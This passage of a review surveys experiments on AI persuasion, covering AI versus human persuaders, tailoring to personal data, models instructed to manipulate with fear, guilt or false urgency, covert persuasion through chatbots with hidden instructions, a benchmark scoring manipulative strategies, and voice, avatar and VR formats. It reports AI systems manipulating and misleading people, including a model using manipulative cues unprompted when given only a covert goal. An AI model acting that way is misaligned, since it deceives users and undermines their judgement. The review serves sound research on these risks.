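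This suggests that people learn to distrust a misleading AI, but perhaps only when they already know the answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used harder questions about subjects such as physics and probability, which people in a pilot test answered correctly only 47% of the time. In one experiment, an LLM argued either for the correct answer to each of four questions or for the wrong answer to each. It then argued against a correct answer that the participant had given. Participants were, on average, 95% sure of these answers.

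Among participants who had seen the correct answer after each question, the AI that had always been right changed the minds of 67%, and the AI that had always been wrong changed the minds of 21%. Participants who had received no feedback couldn't check the answers, and the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for the AI that had always been right, a difference small enough to be chance.

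The experiment also shows that a conversation persuades more people than the answer alone. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only a single line from the "LLM Assistant" giving its answer. That changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% for a conversation.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with untrained people. Participants chose the AI's answer 83% of the time and the humans' 65%, counting conversations in which the persuader agreed with them from the start. In the first conversation where participant and persuader disagreed, GPT-5 won 83% of the time and the humans 50%. GPT-5 won 90% of final disagreements after four correct answers but only 55% after two correct and two wrong, while a perfect record barely helped the human persuaders.

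These results bear on Barnes's idea of an assistant that earns trust by being right about things the user can check. People gave GPT-5 most of that trust before it had any track record, and its record then mattered mainly because errors could reduce that trust. Mistaking it for a human does not explain the trust, since 94% of those who talked to it correctly judged that it was an AI.

These studies don't establish what made the AI persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that emphatic words such as "completely" partly accounted for Claude's advantage, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI models used fewer such words than humans did and were still more persuasive. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, an AI that opened with flattery was more likely to succeed, but the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the success.

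### Why an earlier review found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was no more persuasive than humans. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, the estimate would be half a point and the top of the interval would be a little over two points.

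The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because most of the older studies tested something different. The review covered studies available by May 2025. Five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Two of those seven measured only how effective readers thought the message was, not whether it changed their minds. The review and the quiz study are not independent evidence, because an early version of the quiz study was one of the seven studies in the review.

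The comparisons varied far more than chance would explain, which the average conceals. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of the variation to the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote one message, and says this is why newer studies find AI ahead. That may be right, but the review by Hölbling and colleagues is weak support for it. None of the three factors had a clear effect when examined separately. A calculation with all three together explained 82% of the variation, but it estimated five effects from 12 data points. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were equal, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this calculation may be fitting noise.

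The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that the amount of text each side writes is a better explanation. If AI's lead over experts disappears when it writes as little as they do, that lead should also be hard to find in studies where both sides write one short message. Five of the review's comparisons used messages of under 200 words. In the newer studies where AI won, it wrote four to five times as much as its human rivals. Claude wrote 70 words for each quiz question, compared with 14 for the humans, and GPT-5's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for the humans.

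Length can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found no clear link between word count and success after accounting for other features of the text. The human persuaders also differed in knowledge. Jones and colleagues' volunteers had to defend answers they often didn't understand. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Newer models are probably also better persuaders, but these studies changed the model, the format and the opponents together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

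### Measured against the three thresholds

Current AI persuades better than ordinary people in typed conversation. Hackenburg, Liu and Jones all found this, with different models and tasks. Hackenburg and Liu paid the human persuaders for success.

AI also meets the definition of superhuman persuasion for one task, changing a stranger's opinion about policy in a typed conversation of about 15 minutes. How far this extends depends on whether the people tested were the best available. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes typical professionals from people at the peak of human ability, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. World-champion debaters are at the peak of competitive debating, but debates don't normally involve typing to one person who can leave. The researchers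 also disabled copying and pasting, which kept out AI-written text but stopped the experts from using prepared answers.

The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150, so they could say much more in a headset conversation. An AI would gain much less from switching to speech, because people can't listen as fast as they can skim text. One of its average messages would take about two minutes to say aloud. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from producing more words, a virtual salesperson that has to talk should have a smaller lead over a human one, unless the glasses also display text or its voice and body make it more persuasive.

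None of these experiments showed an AI close to the third threshold, at which it could get almost anyone to do almost anything. When Claude argued for wrong quiz answers, people rejected them more than half the time. The most striking result was GPT-5's 90% success rate, but it came from puzzles about physics and probability, where people lose nothing by changing their answers.

### Paid conversations with strangers

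Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and received money or course credit. AI's advantage in the policy studies appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, so it doesn't depend on one type of volunteer. But people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

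Payment also guarantees that the conversation happens. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

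The open conversation changed views by 0.36 standard deviations and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion by 0.034. In a vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 21 points and 1 point. The main obstacle to hidden persuasion was a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

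Hidden persuasion worked better when the subject was certain to come up. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' views became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than those of users who got a balanced account, and some of the difference remained three weeks later.

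Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to converse with chatbots probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy. The conclusion applies less well to Rosenberg's coffeehouse, where the couple at the next table start talking about cars without the customer raising the subject.

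## Experiments on tailoring and manipulative tactics

An AI persuader can exploit a listener's psychology by fitting its message to her personality, or by using tactics such as fear and guilt that weaken her judgement. Both approaches have a reputation for being powerful. To test this, researchers have to compare them with an ordinary, well-argued case for the same thing, but several of the best-known experiments made an easier comparison.

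### Advertisements written for a personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT write messages for different kinds of people. One prompt asked for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants rated which of the two advertisements was more effective and filled in a personality questionnaire. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the extravert's version. Openness to experience and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness did not. In a repeat with 471 people, the preferences were about as strong among participants who knew that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

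Results for other products and traits were less consistent. For Nike trainers, only openness and extraversion predicted which advertisement people preferred. Messages about exercise did not clearly work better when they matched a person's tendency to pursue gains or avoid losses. Appeals for climate action that invoked a moral value worked better with people who shared that value, but only for three of the five values tested.

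People might prefer an advertisement tailored to their personality and still not want the product, so Matz and colleagues also asked what they would pay. In a preregistered experiment, 320 participants each saw only one version of an iPhone advertisement and one version of a political speech. They again rated messages that matched their personality as more effective, but matching had no clear effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

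*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports a similar pattern with real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model scored each advertisement for how much it would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. Participants found an advertisement more persuasive when its score was close to their own level of openness. Here too, participants were rating the messages, so the result doesn't show that anyone's politics changed.

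### A debate opponent with six facts

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion among 900 people who debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

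When GPT-4 had personal facts about the person it was debating, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human debater who had none (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was 21.9% (interval −16.2% to 77.3%). Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

Only a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4 can show whether the six facts made it more persuasive, even though one version's result is statistically significant and the other's is not. The original article reported a significant difference between the versions, but the team had made a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) puts the advantage of the version with personal data at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with both no benefit from tailoring and a very large one. Only 150 people debated each version,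 which is too few to narrow the range.

The text of the debates doesn't settle the matter either, because GPT-4's arguments were similar in tone, length and analytical style whether or not it had the facts.

### A good generic message is hard to beat

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored messages with the best generic message GPT-4 could write. They collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four political issues, using between one and nine of the facts. Another group received a generic argument, and a third received one tailored to false facts about the reader.

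The generic message shifted opinion by 6.2 points, the tailored one by 4.8 and the one with false facts by 3.1. Only the difference between the generic message and the one with false facts was statistically significant. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The measured effect of tailoring depends heavily on what the tailored message is compared with. Tailored messages appear to do 1.7 points better than messages meant for someone else but 1.4 points worse than generic ones. Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues compared messages for different personalities with each other, and an advertisement can do better in that comparison without being better than a good advertisement for everyone.

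The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without, so researchers should ask which method of tailoring works best and by how much, rather than whether tailoring can work. This holds for an ideal persuader, who would ignore the data when it was useless. But GPT-4 had instructions to use the data, and on two of the four issues its tailored messages did clearly worse than the generic one. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages shifted opinion by 7.3 points, compared with 11.9 for the generic message.

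*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Tailoring beside the other ways to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant.

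The researchers tried three methods of tailoring the model's replies to each participant. In the simplest, the model's prompt included the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations labelled with those details and nine facts about the participant, such as age and political party. The third used a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies. Given the same personal data, it picked the reply it predicted would persuade that participant most.

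Together, the three methods added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5% (interval 0.22 to 0.64 points). No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The table compares this gain with other changes.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model without personal data, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
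| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, open-source models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, while instructions raised it by up to 27%. The researchers trained the reward model, one example of post-training, on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, it chose among at least 12 possible replies. With its help, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for the leading commercial models, and close to the gain from tailoring. The reward model therefore had a much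 larger effect than tailoring mainly in less polished systems.

The size of the tailoring effect helps explain why smaller studies disagree. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, Lehr's rule requires about 54,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.43 points. A study with 150 people per group can reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points. Adjusting for people's starting opinions lowers both figures, but not by enough for a small study to reliably detect an effect of this size.

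Some of the instructions tested psychological strategies instead of personal data. In moral reframing, the persuader presents a position in terms of the other person's values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging before making a case. Both strategies did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most persuasive instruction, to use facts and evidence, also produced the largest number of checkable claims, in line with the later contests against human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the psychological strategies may work better for human persuaders, for example because people see AI as less empathetic.

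When the 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But these errors don't seem to explain the model's persuasiveness. In one test, telling a model to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points without making it more persuasive. This increase was small, so a much larger one might still make a model more persuasive.

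A campaign could combine these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### What a longer history could add

The tailoring experiments differed in almost every respect that matters.

| Experiment | What the AI knew | Compared with | Outcome | Result for tailoring |
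|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements and appeals fitted to personality or values | Usually one trait or value | Mostly messages for other kinds of people | Mostly ratings of the message | Better ratings for some traits |
| Debates with GPT-4 | Six facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Agreement after the debate | Unclear |
| Messages on four political issues | One to nine facts | The best generic message | Support for the position | No clear benefit |
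| Conversations on 707 political issues | Starting opinion and reasons, in some versions with nine facts | Conversations without that data | Agreement after the conversation | Gain of 0.43 points |

None of these systems had much information about the person, often nothing more detailed than her age or political party. Research on digital twins suggests that a long record of her choices would predict her responses better.

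Whether better predictions would make someone easier to persuade depends on why tailoring has done so little so far. Suppose a persuader has two arguments, each of which suits half the listeners. If the right argument shifts a listener by 8.9 points and the wrong one by 8.1, always choosing the right one gains only 0.4 points over choosing at random. People then react so similarly that no amount of data would help much. The gain is also 0.4 points if the right argument shifts a listener by 10.5 points and the wrong one by 6.5, but the persuader chooses correctly only 60% of the time. Better data could then raise the gain to 2 points.

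Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations for their result, which their experiment can't separate. The best arguments may not depend on who the listener is. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a demographic group believes, or write to the group's most common opinion and so put off everyone who doesn't fit the stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their two critics that the experiment doesn't show that AI tailoring is ineffective. They had already suggested that their result might be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring.

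The *Science* study is stronger evidence that people react similarly, because its models had each listener's own reasons for their opinion. The paper interprets its results this way. But participants in every group typed replies, so a model without advance information could still respond to any objections they raised. The study therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already involves some tailoring. It also covered only politics, and people may differ more in what they want from a car than in how they react to an argument about taxes.

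More data could also be hard to use well. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it addressed the traits one by one instead of combining them, so the researchers used only each person's most extreme trait. That was a 2023 model, and newer ones may do better.

A fair test of tailoring would compare what customers buy from an AI given their real history, an AI given a stranger's history and an AI given no history. None of the experiments in the table made this comparison or used readings from the body, which researchers have tested separately.

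### Telling a model to manipulate

Manipulative tactics don't require a profile of the target; false urgency, for example, can work on a customer the seller has never met. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such tactics in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

Participants first rated their view of a policy, an investment or a health product on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group talked to an AI that had a covert goal, such as getting them to support a policy, and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to an AI that had the same covert goal but no instructions to use such tactics, and that was told not to deceive them or invent information. The third turned over static cards with one-sided arguments.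 Afterwards, everyone gave a final view and decided whether to act on it.

The choices were realistic but mostly invented. In the policy experiments, people considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition, and could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one of which was stronger but had a higher risk of side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial.

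The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt those around them, and making people doubt their own perception. An LLM judge checked every reply in the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. An AI that a sponsor gives something to sell may therefore use some manipulation even if the sponsor doesn't ask for it.

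The exact percentages are uncertain because manipulation is hard to recognise. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance, and even less with lay raters. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either figure, since the same judge assessed both groups.

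### More cues, not reliably more influence

The table shows the share of participants in each group who changed sides or took an action. The rows on changing sides cover only people who initially opposed the side that the AI or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Static cards | AI with a covert goal | AI with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
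| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no statistically clear difference to any outcome. The share of participants who changed sides differed by about 3 or 4 percentage points between the two AI groups, with an interval of roughly −2 to 10. Manipulation may therefore have made the AI moderately more persuasive, but not in proportion to the increase in manipulative cues.

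The instructions did, however, clearly increase the share of people who changed their preferred supplement. They also made people who already leaned towards the promoted fund or supplement more likely to move much further in that direction. These were three of 12 comparisons between the two AI groups, and none of the three involved an action. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance and health conversations, so they can't say whether manipulation produced these differences. The instructions might have worked in another way, such as by making the model more forceful in general.

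Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user. However, nobody randomised the individual cues, and an AI might appeal to guilt more often when a person is already resisting. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, because there were many tactics and outcomes and no correction for the number of tests.

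### Domains, countries and the cards

Compared with the cards, AI had its largest effect on financial choices and its smallest on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people learned more about the funds by asking questions than by reading the cards. Gemini's safety training may have made it more cautious about health. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other domains.

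But part of the difference came from the cards. The health cards showed fictional focus-group reviews, which persuaded more people than the supposed search results and analysts' opinions in the other domains. The AI instructed to manipulate persuaded more of its opponents in health (55%) than in policy (49%), but its advantage over the cards was smaller in health (9 points) than in policy (18 points).

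The cards also differ from the AI in too many ways to isolate the effect of manipulation. They can't answer questions or respond to objections, so an honest AI might also have influenced people more than the cards did. No group in the experiments talked to an AI that openly argued for the same side by fair means. The experiments can therefore show that a conversation with a covertly motivated AI often influences people more than one-sided reading does, but not how much of that influence came from manipulation. The closest substitute is the AI that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and in the policy experiments it influenced people about as much as the AI with those instructions.

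Outcomes also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans were more alike. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, though fewer of them strengthened an existing view. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their view of a policy and to donate.

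These figures show that an experiment on Americans is a poor basis for predicting how people elsewhere will behave after such a conversation. They don't show that AI manipulates Indians more easily. The researchers pooled the AI groups with the card group when they compared countries, so the same pattern would appear if Indians were more willing in general to sign petitions or donate. The policies and sums of money also differed between the countries.

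### Scores from simulated users

Testing thousands of people is slow and raises ethical problems, so researchers also test models on simulated users. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios in which someone asks an AI for help, such as choosing a product or coping with distress. An instruction that only the assistant could see set its main objective. Thirteen models played the assistant, and GPT-4o played a user with assigned habits and weaknesses. After four turns, GPT-4o also scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

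The four models with average totals above 30 out of a possible 150 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 was equally capable and scored lower, so greater capability doesn't necessarily bring more manipulation.

The benchmark also rated how well the simulated user kept its own judgement. When scores were averaged by model and scenario type, this resistance correlated with the manipulation score at −0.89. That seems to contradict the Google DeepMind study, where more manipulation did not clearly increase influence. Emotional blackmail was most strongly linked to lower resistance in the simulation, whereas appeals to guilt were associated with less influence on real people.

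The human evidence deserves more weight because GPT-4o played the person under pressure, judged the pressure and judged the response, so its assumptions about manipulation could have shaped all three. For example, if it predicts that blackmail will succeed, it may write a user who gives in. LLMs playing people can also be swayed by things that don't sway people. In one case, repetition alone changed their beliefs more than arguments did. The judge also read the assistant's private reasoning, so a model could score highly for intentions that never appeared in its messages to the user. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack real people's unpredictable emotions and ways of resisting.

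Simulated users can also change the persuader's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with an LLM, the share of manipulative replies rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the persuader was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a covert goal. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse, though they could also prompt the persuader more aggressively when no person was at risk.

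*CogManip* is more informative about how one model behaves under different instructions, because the simulated user and the judge stay the same. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer users towards an outcome or keep them talking, it used more emotional blackmail and encouraged more dependence. When they told it to be objective and respect users' autonomy, it did less of both. The same instructions hardly changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

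## Experiments with voices, avatars and headsets

Almost all the experiments on persuasion described so far used written text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text still matters, since political campaigns send billions of text messages in an election cycle and much public argument is typed online. But the salesperson in the showroom also has a voice, a body and a place beside the car. Any of these could make it more or less persuasive, and experiments can test this most clearly by adding them one at a time.

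In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking with an AI to reading a single persuasive message that the AI had written. With GPT-4o, the conversation shifted opinion by 2.9 points (41%) more than the message did, and with GPT-4.5, by 3.6 points (52%) more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. No experiment on voices or faces has measured a change in opinion nearly as precisely.

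### From typing to speech

Speech may make an AI less persuasive, because it leaves less room for the long, claim-filled messages that AI wrote when it persuaded people better than human experts did.

Moore and colleagues, who built the Bayesian simulation of a person changing their mind, also ran a small spoken version of their experiment. Twenty-four people argued aloud with GPT-5 over four turns while a transcript appeared on the screen, and 32 people typed their side of the argument instead. Both groups' opinions moved towards GPT-5's side clearly more than those of a control group of nine people, who typed about an unrelated subject.

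The researchers didn't test speech directly against typing. By Lehr's rule, a comparison of groups this size could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is 19 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 25. The set-up also removed the main disadvantage of speech, which is that it leaves room for fewer claims. GPT-5 had instructions to keep each reply to 300 characters or about 30 seconds of audio, whichever was shorter. That is roughly 50 words, far fewer than AI wrote per message in the policy experiments, so typed replies couldn't contain many claims either. The result shows that a strong model can persuade people in short spoken replies, but not whether speech is more or less persuasive than writing.

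### Meeting an older self

*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and an animated face, using a program that played participants as they might be in 30 years. Participants described their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph of themselves, and software aged the photograph. Claude 4 then invented memories for the older self, such as a rewarding moment from the career the participant wanted.

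Each of the four groups had 23 people, and the conversations lasted seven to ten minutes. One group typed to the older self next to its still portrait. A second talked to it and heard it answer in a clone of their own voice. A third saw the portrait's face and lips move in time with the cloned voice. A control group talked to a neutral voice with no such history.

All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control conversation did. The gain was 0.60 points on the questionnaire's scale with text, 0.76 with voice and 0.74 with the animated face. The face's largest lead was in how vividly people could picture their future selves, which rose by 1.08 points, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. None of the differences between the three versions was statistically significant. The animated face's average realism rating was slightly below those of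 the other two.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that what the AI says matters more than the form it takes, and that cheap text systems can replace expensive avatars. With 23 people per group, the study is too small to support conclusions this strong, since it would probably miss any advantage of avatars smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The participants also had little reason to resist, because the AI was repeating their own hopes to them. A face might matter more, or less, when a stranger argues for something the listener opposes.

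The format changed what people talked about. In the text version, 53% of messages were about careers and business, and 19% were reflections on life and the future. The share of reflections was 26% with voice and 31% with the animated face. If people discuss more personal matters aloud, a persuader could learn more about them from a spoken conversation, even if speech itself is no more persuasive than text.

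### Talking pictures and greener shampoo

The largest test of avatars is *Whale You Go Green?*, an MIT study that randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of about 95 (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Four groups talked about sustainable consumption for at least five minutes with an AI character that had a picture and a voice. The characters were a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot with the same kind of ordinary, unnamed persona as the woman. The sixth had no conversation.

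Before and after, everyone did a simulated shopping task on a screen. In each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit), they chose between two equally priced products, one of which had less packaging. About two months later, the researchers invited them to repeat the task. The table shows the number of greener choices out of four. The differences from the group without a conversation are adjusted for people's starting scores and personal characteristics.

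| Group | Change straight after | Difference from no conversation | Difference about two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | 0.49 (interval 0.22 to 0.76) | 0.66 (0.22 to 1.10) |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | +1.07 | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | 0.45 (−0.02 to 0.92) |
| Emma Watson likeness | +0.89 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.29 (−0.18 to 0.76) |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76) |
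| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.50 to 0.40) |
| No conversation | +0.57 | | |

All four speaking characters had an immediate effect, and the text chatbot had none. The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because neither had a famous or appealing identity. The woman's effect exceeded the chatbot's by 0.40 greener choices per person (interval 0.10 to 0.67), or two for every five people. The four characters did not differ clearly from one another, so the study found no clear added effect from a celebrity's face.

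Unlike the chatbot, the woman had a face and a synthetic voice, and participants spoke to her instead of typing. The pictures didn't move, so the face may have had no effect. People can also say far more in five minutes than they can type, so the spoken conversations may have included more content. The software also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the chatbot's replies and the voice company ElevenLabs running the spoken sessions.

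The chatbot was also a weak baseline. All the characters had the same facts about packaging, but their instructions let them volunteer only one comparison with refills and otherwise give figures only when asked. In the policy experiments, by contrast, the most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts. An avatar that is more persuasive than this restricted chatbot might therefore not be more persuasive than one that can use facts freely.

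The shopping task involved no real purchases and came straight after a conversation about packaging. Even people who had no conversation made an average of 0.57 more green choices the second time they did the task, which suggests that many worked out what it was about. Speaking with a character may have made the task's purpose more obvious without changing what people would buy in a shop. No group became clearly more willing than the control group to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, and support for climate policy didn't clearly change either. Only the whale clearly improved people's general attitudes to the environment.

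### What was left after two months

Only 287 people, half of the original sample, provided usable data at the follow-up. They were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who didn't, although the six groups lost similar shares of their members. By then, only the group that had talked to the whale character was still clearly ahead of the people who had no conversation.

This doesn't show that the whale was more persuasive than the other characters. Its lead over the average of the other three was 0.33 choices, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.66. The whale group's scores also followed an unusual pattern, since a persuasive effect normally fades. Among those who returned, the group's average rose from 2.02 to 2.86 after the first conversation and then to 3.24 at the follow-up, whereas the other three groups' averages fell by 0.14 to 0.22 after their first conversation.

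One possible explanation is that people could talk to the same character again in between. A software fault left usable records of that middle session for only 142 people, too few for a proper comparison. The follow-up therefore measures the effect of a series of conversations, with an unknown number of people taking part in each, rather than how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn suggest that people remembered the whale when they chose a product. One participant wrote that they now thought about refilling or reusing every product, but people who had talked to other characters gave similar accounts.

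### A listener who comes round

The couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse example would persuade the customer without addressing him. No experiment has shown people such a couple through augmented-reality glasses, but Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a related idea in text. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had GPT-4.1 urge them to eat more healthily.

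In three of the four versions, a second AI character called Yuu joined the conversation as another target of the persuasion and began by raising doubts. Yuu came to agree with the persuader in the third of five turns in two of these versions, and never agreed in the other. People's attitudes changed more when Yuu agreed than when they faced the persuader alone. They changed most when Yuu had also had a friendly chat with them beforehand, and less when Yuu never agreed.

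The interface labelled Yuu a "dialogue agent", so participants could conform to its opinion without mistaking it for a person. Before the conversation began, however, they had all practised rating whether an agent had accepted an argument. This probably drew their attention to Yuu's change of mind, which someone overhearing a conversation in a coffeehouse might ignore. The tactic can also work in reverse, because a companion who remains unconvinced seems to protect people from persuasion.

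Sasaki and Inaba cite an earlier experiment with physical robots that is closer to overhearing. How much people liked a topic changed more when they watched one humanoid robot persuade another than when they were persuaded directly. Whether the same holds for virtual strangers selling a car is unknown.

### Virtual reality against flat screens

Many studies have compared headsets with flat screens, and several meta-analyses have pooled their results. All of the meta-analyses found that VR can influence people, but not all found that it always does so better than simpler media.

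In *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality*, Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe pooled 50 findings from 39 studies and found that VR influenced social attitudes significantly more than non-immersive media did. Embodiment, which in this field usually means giving the user a virtual body, did not clearly change the size of the effect.

*Effects of immersive virtual nature on nature connectedness* reports that, across eight results from six studies, people felt more connected to nature after immersive scenes than after flat ones, by 0.26 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.45). With a difference that large, the average person in a headset would score higher than about 60% of the people who saw the scene on a screen. The advantage was 0.49 for computer-generated scenes, so it must have been smaller for the 360-degree videos that made up the other half of the results.

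Results for headsets are less favourable on empathy. *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* combined 43 studies with 5,644 participants. VR aroused compassion but did not seem to help people imagine another person's point of view, and it raised empathy no more than less advanced methods did. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* found a small-to-moderate overall effect on responses to people at risk of discrimination or exclusion.

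These results are consistent with each other if immersion mainly strengthens feelings about a scene. A forest is more impressive when it surrounds the viewer, but understanding someone else's reasons may depend more on what that person says. A car seller could use immersion to put a customer in the driver's seat on a virtual mountain road, but it would help less with an argument about running costs.

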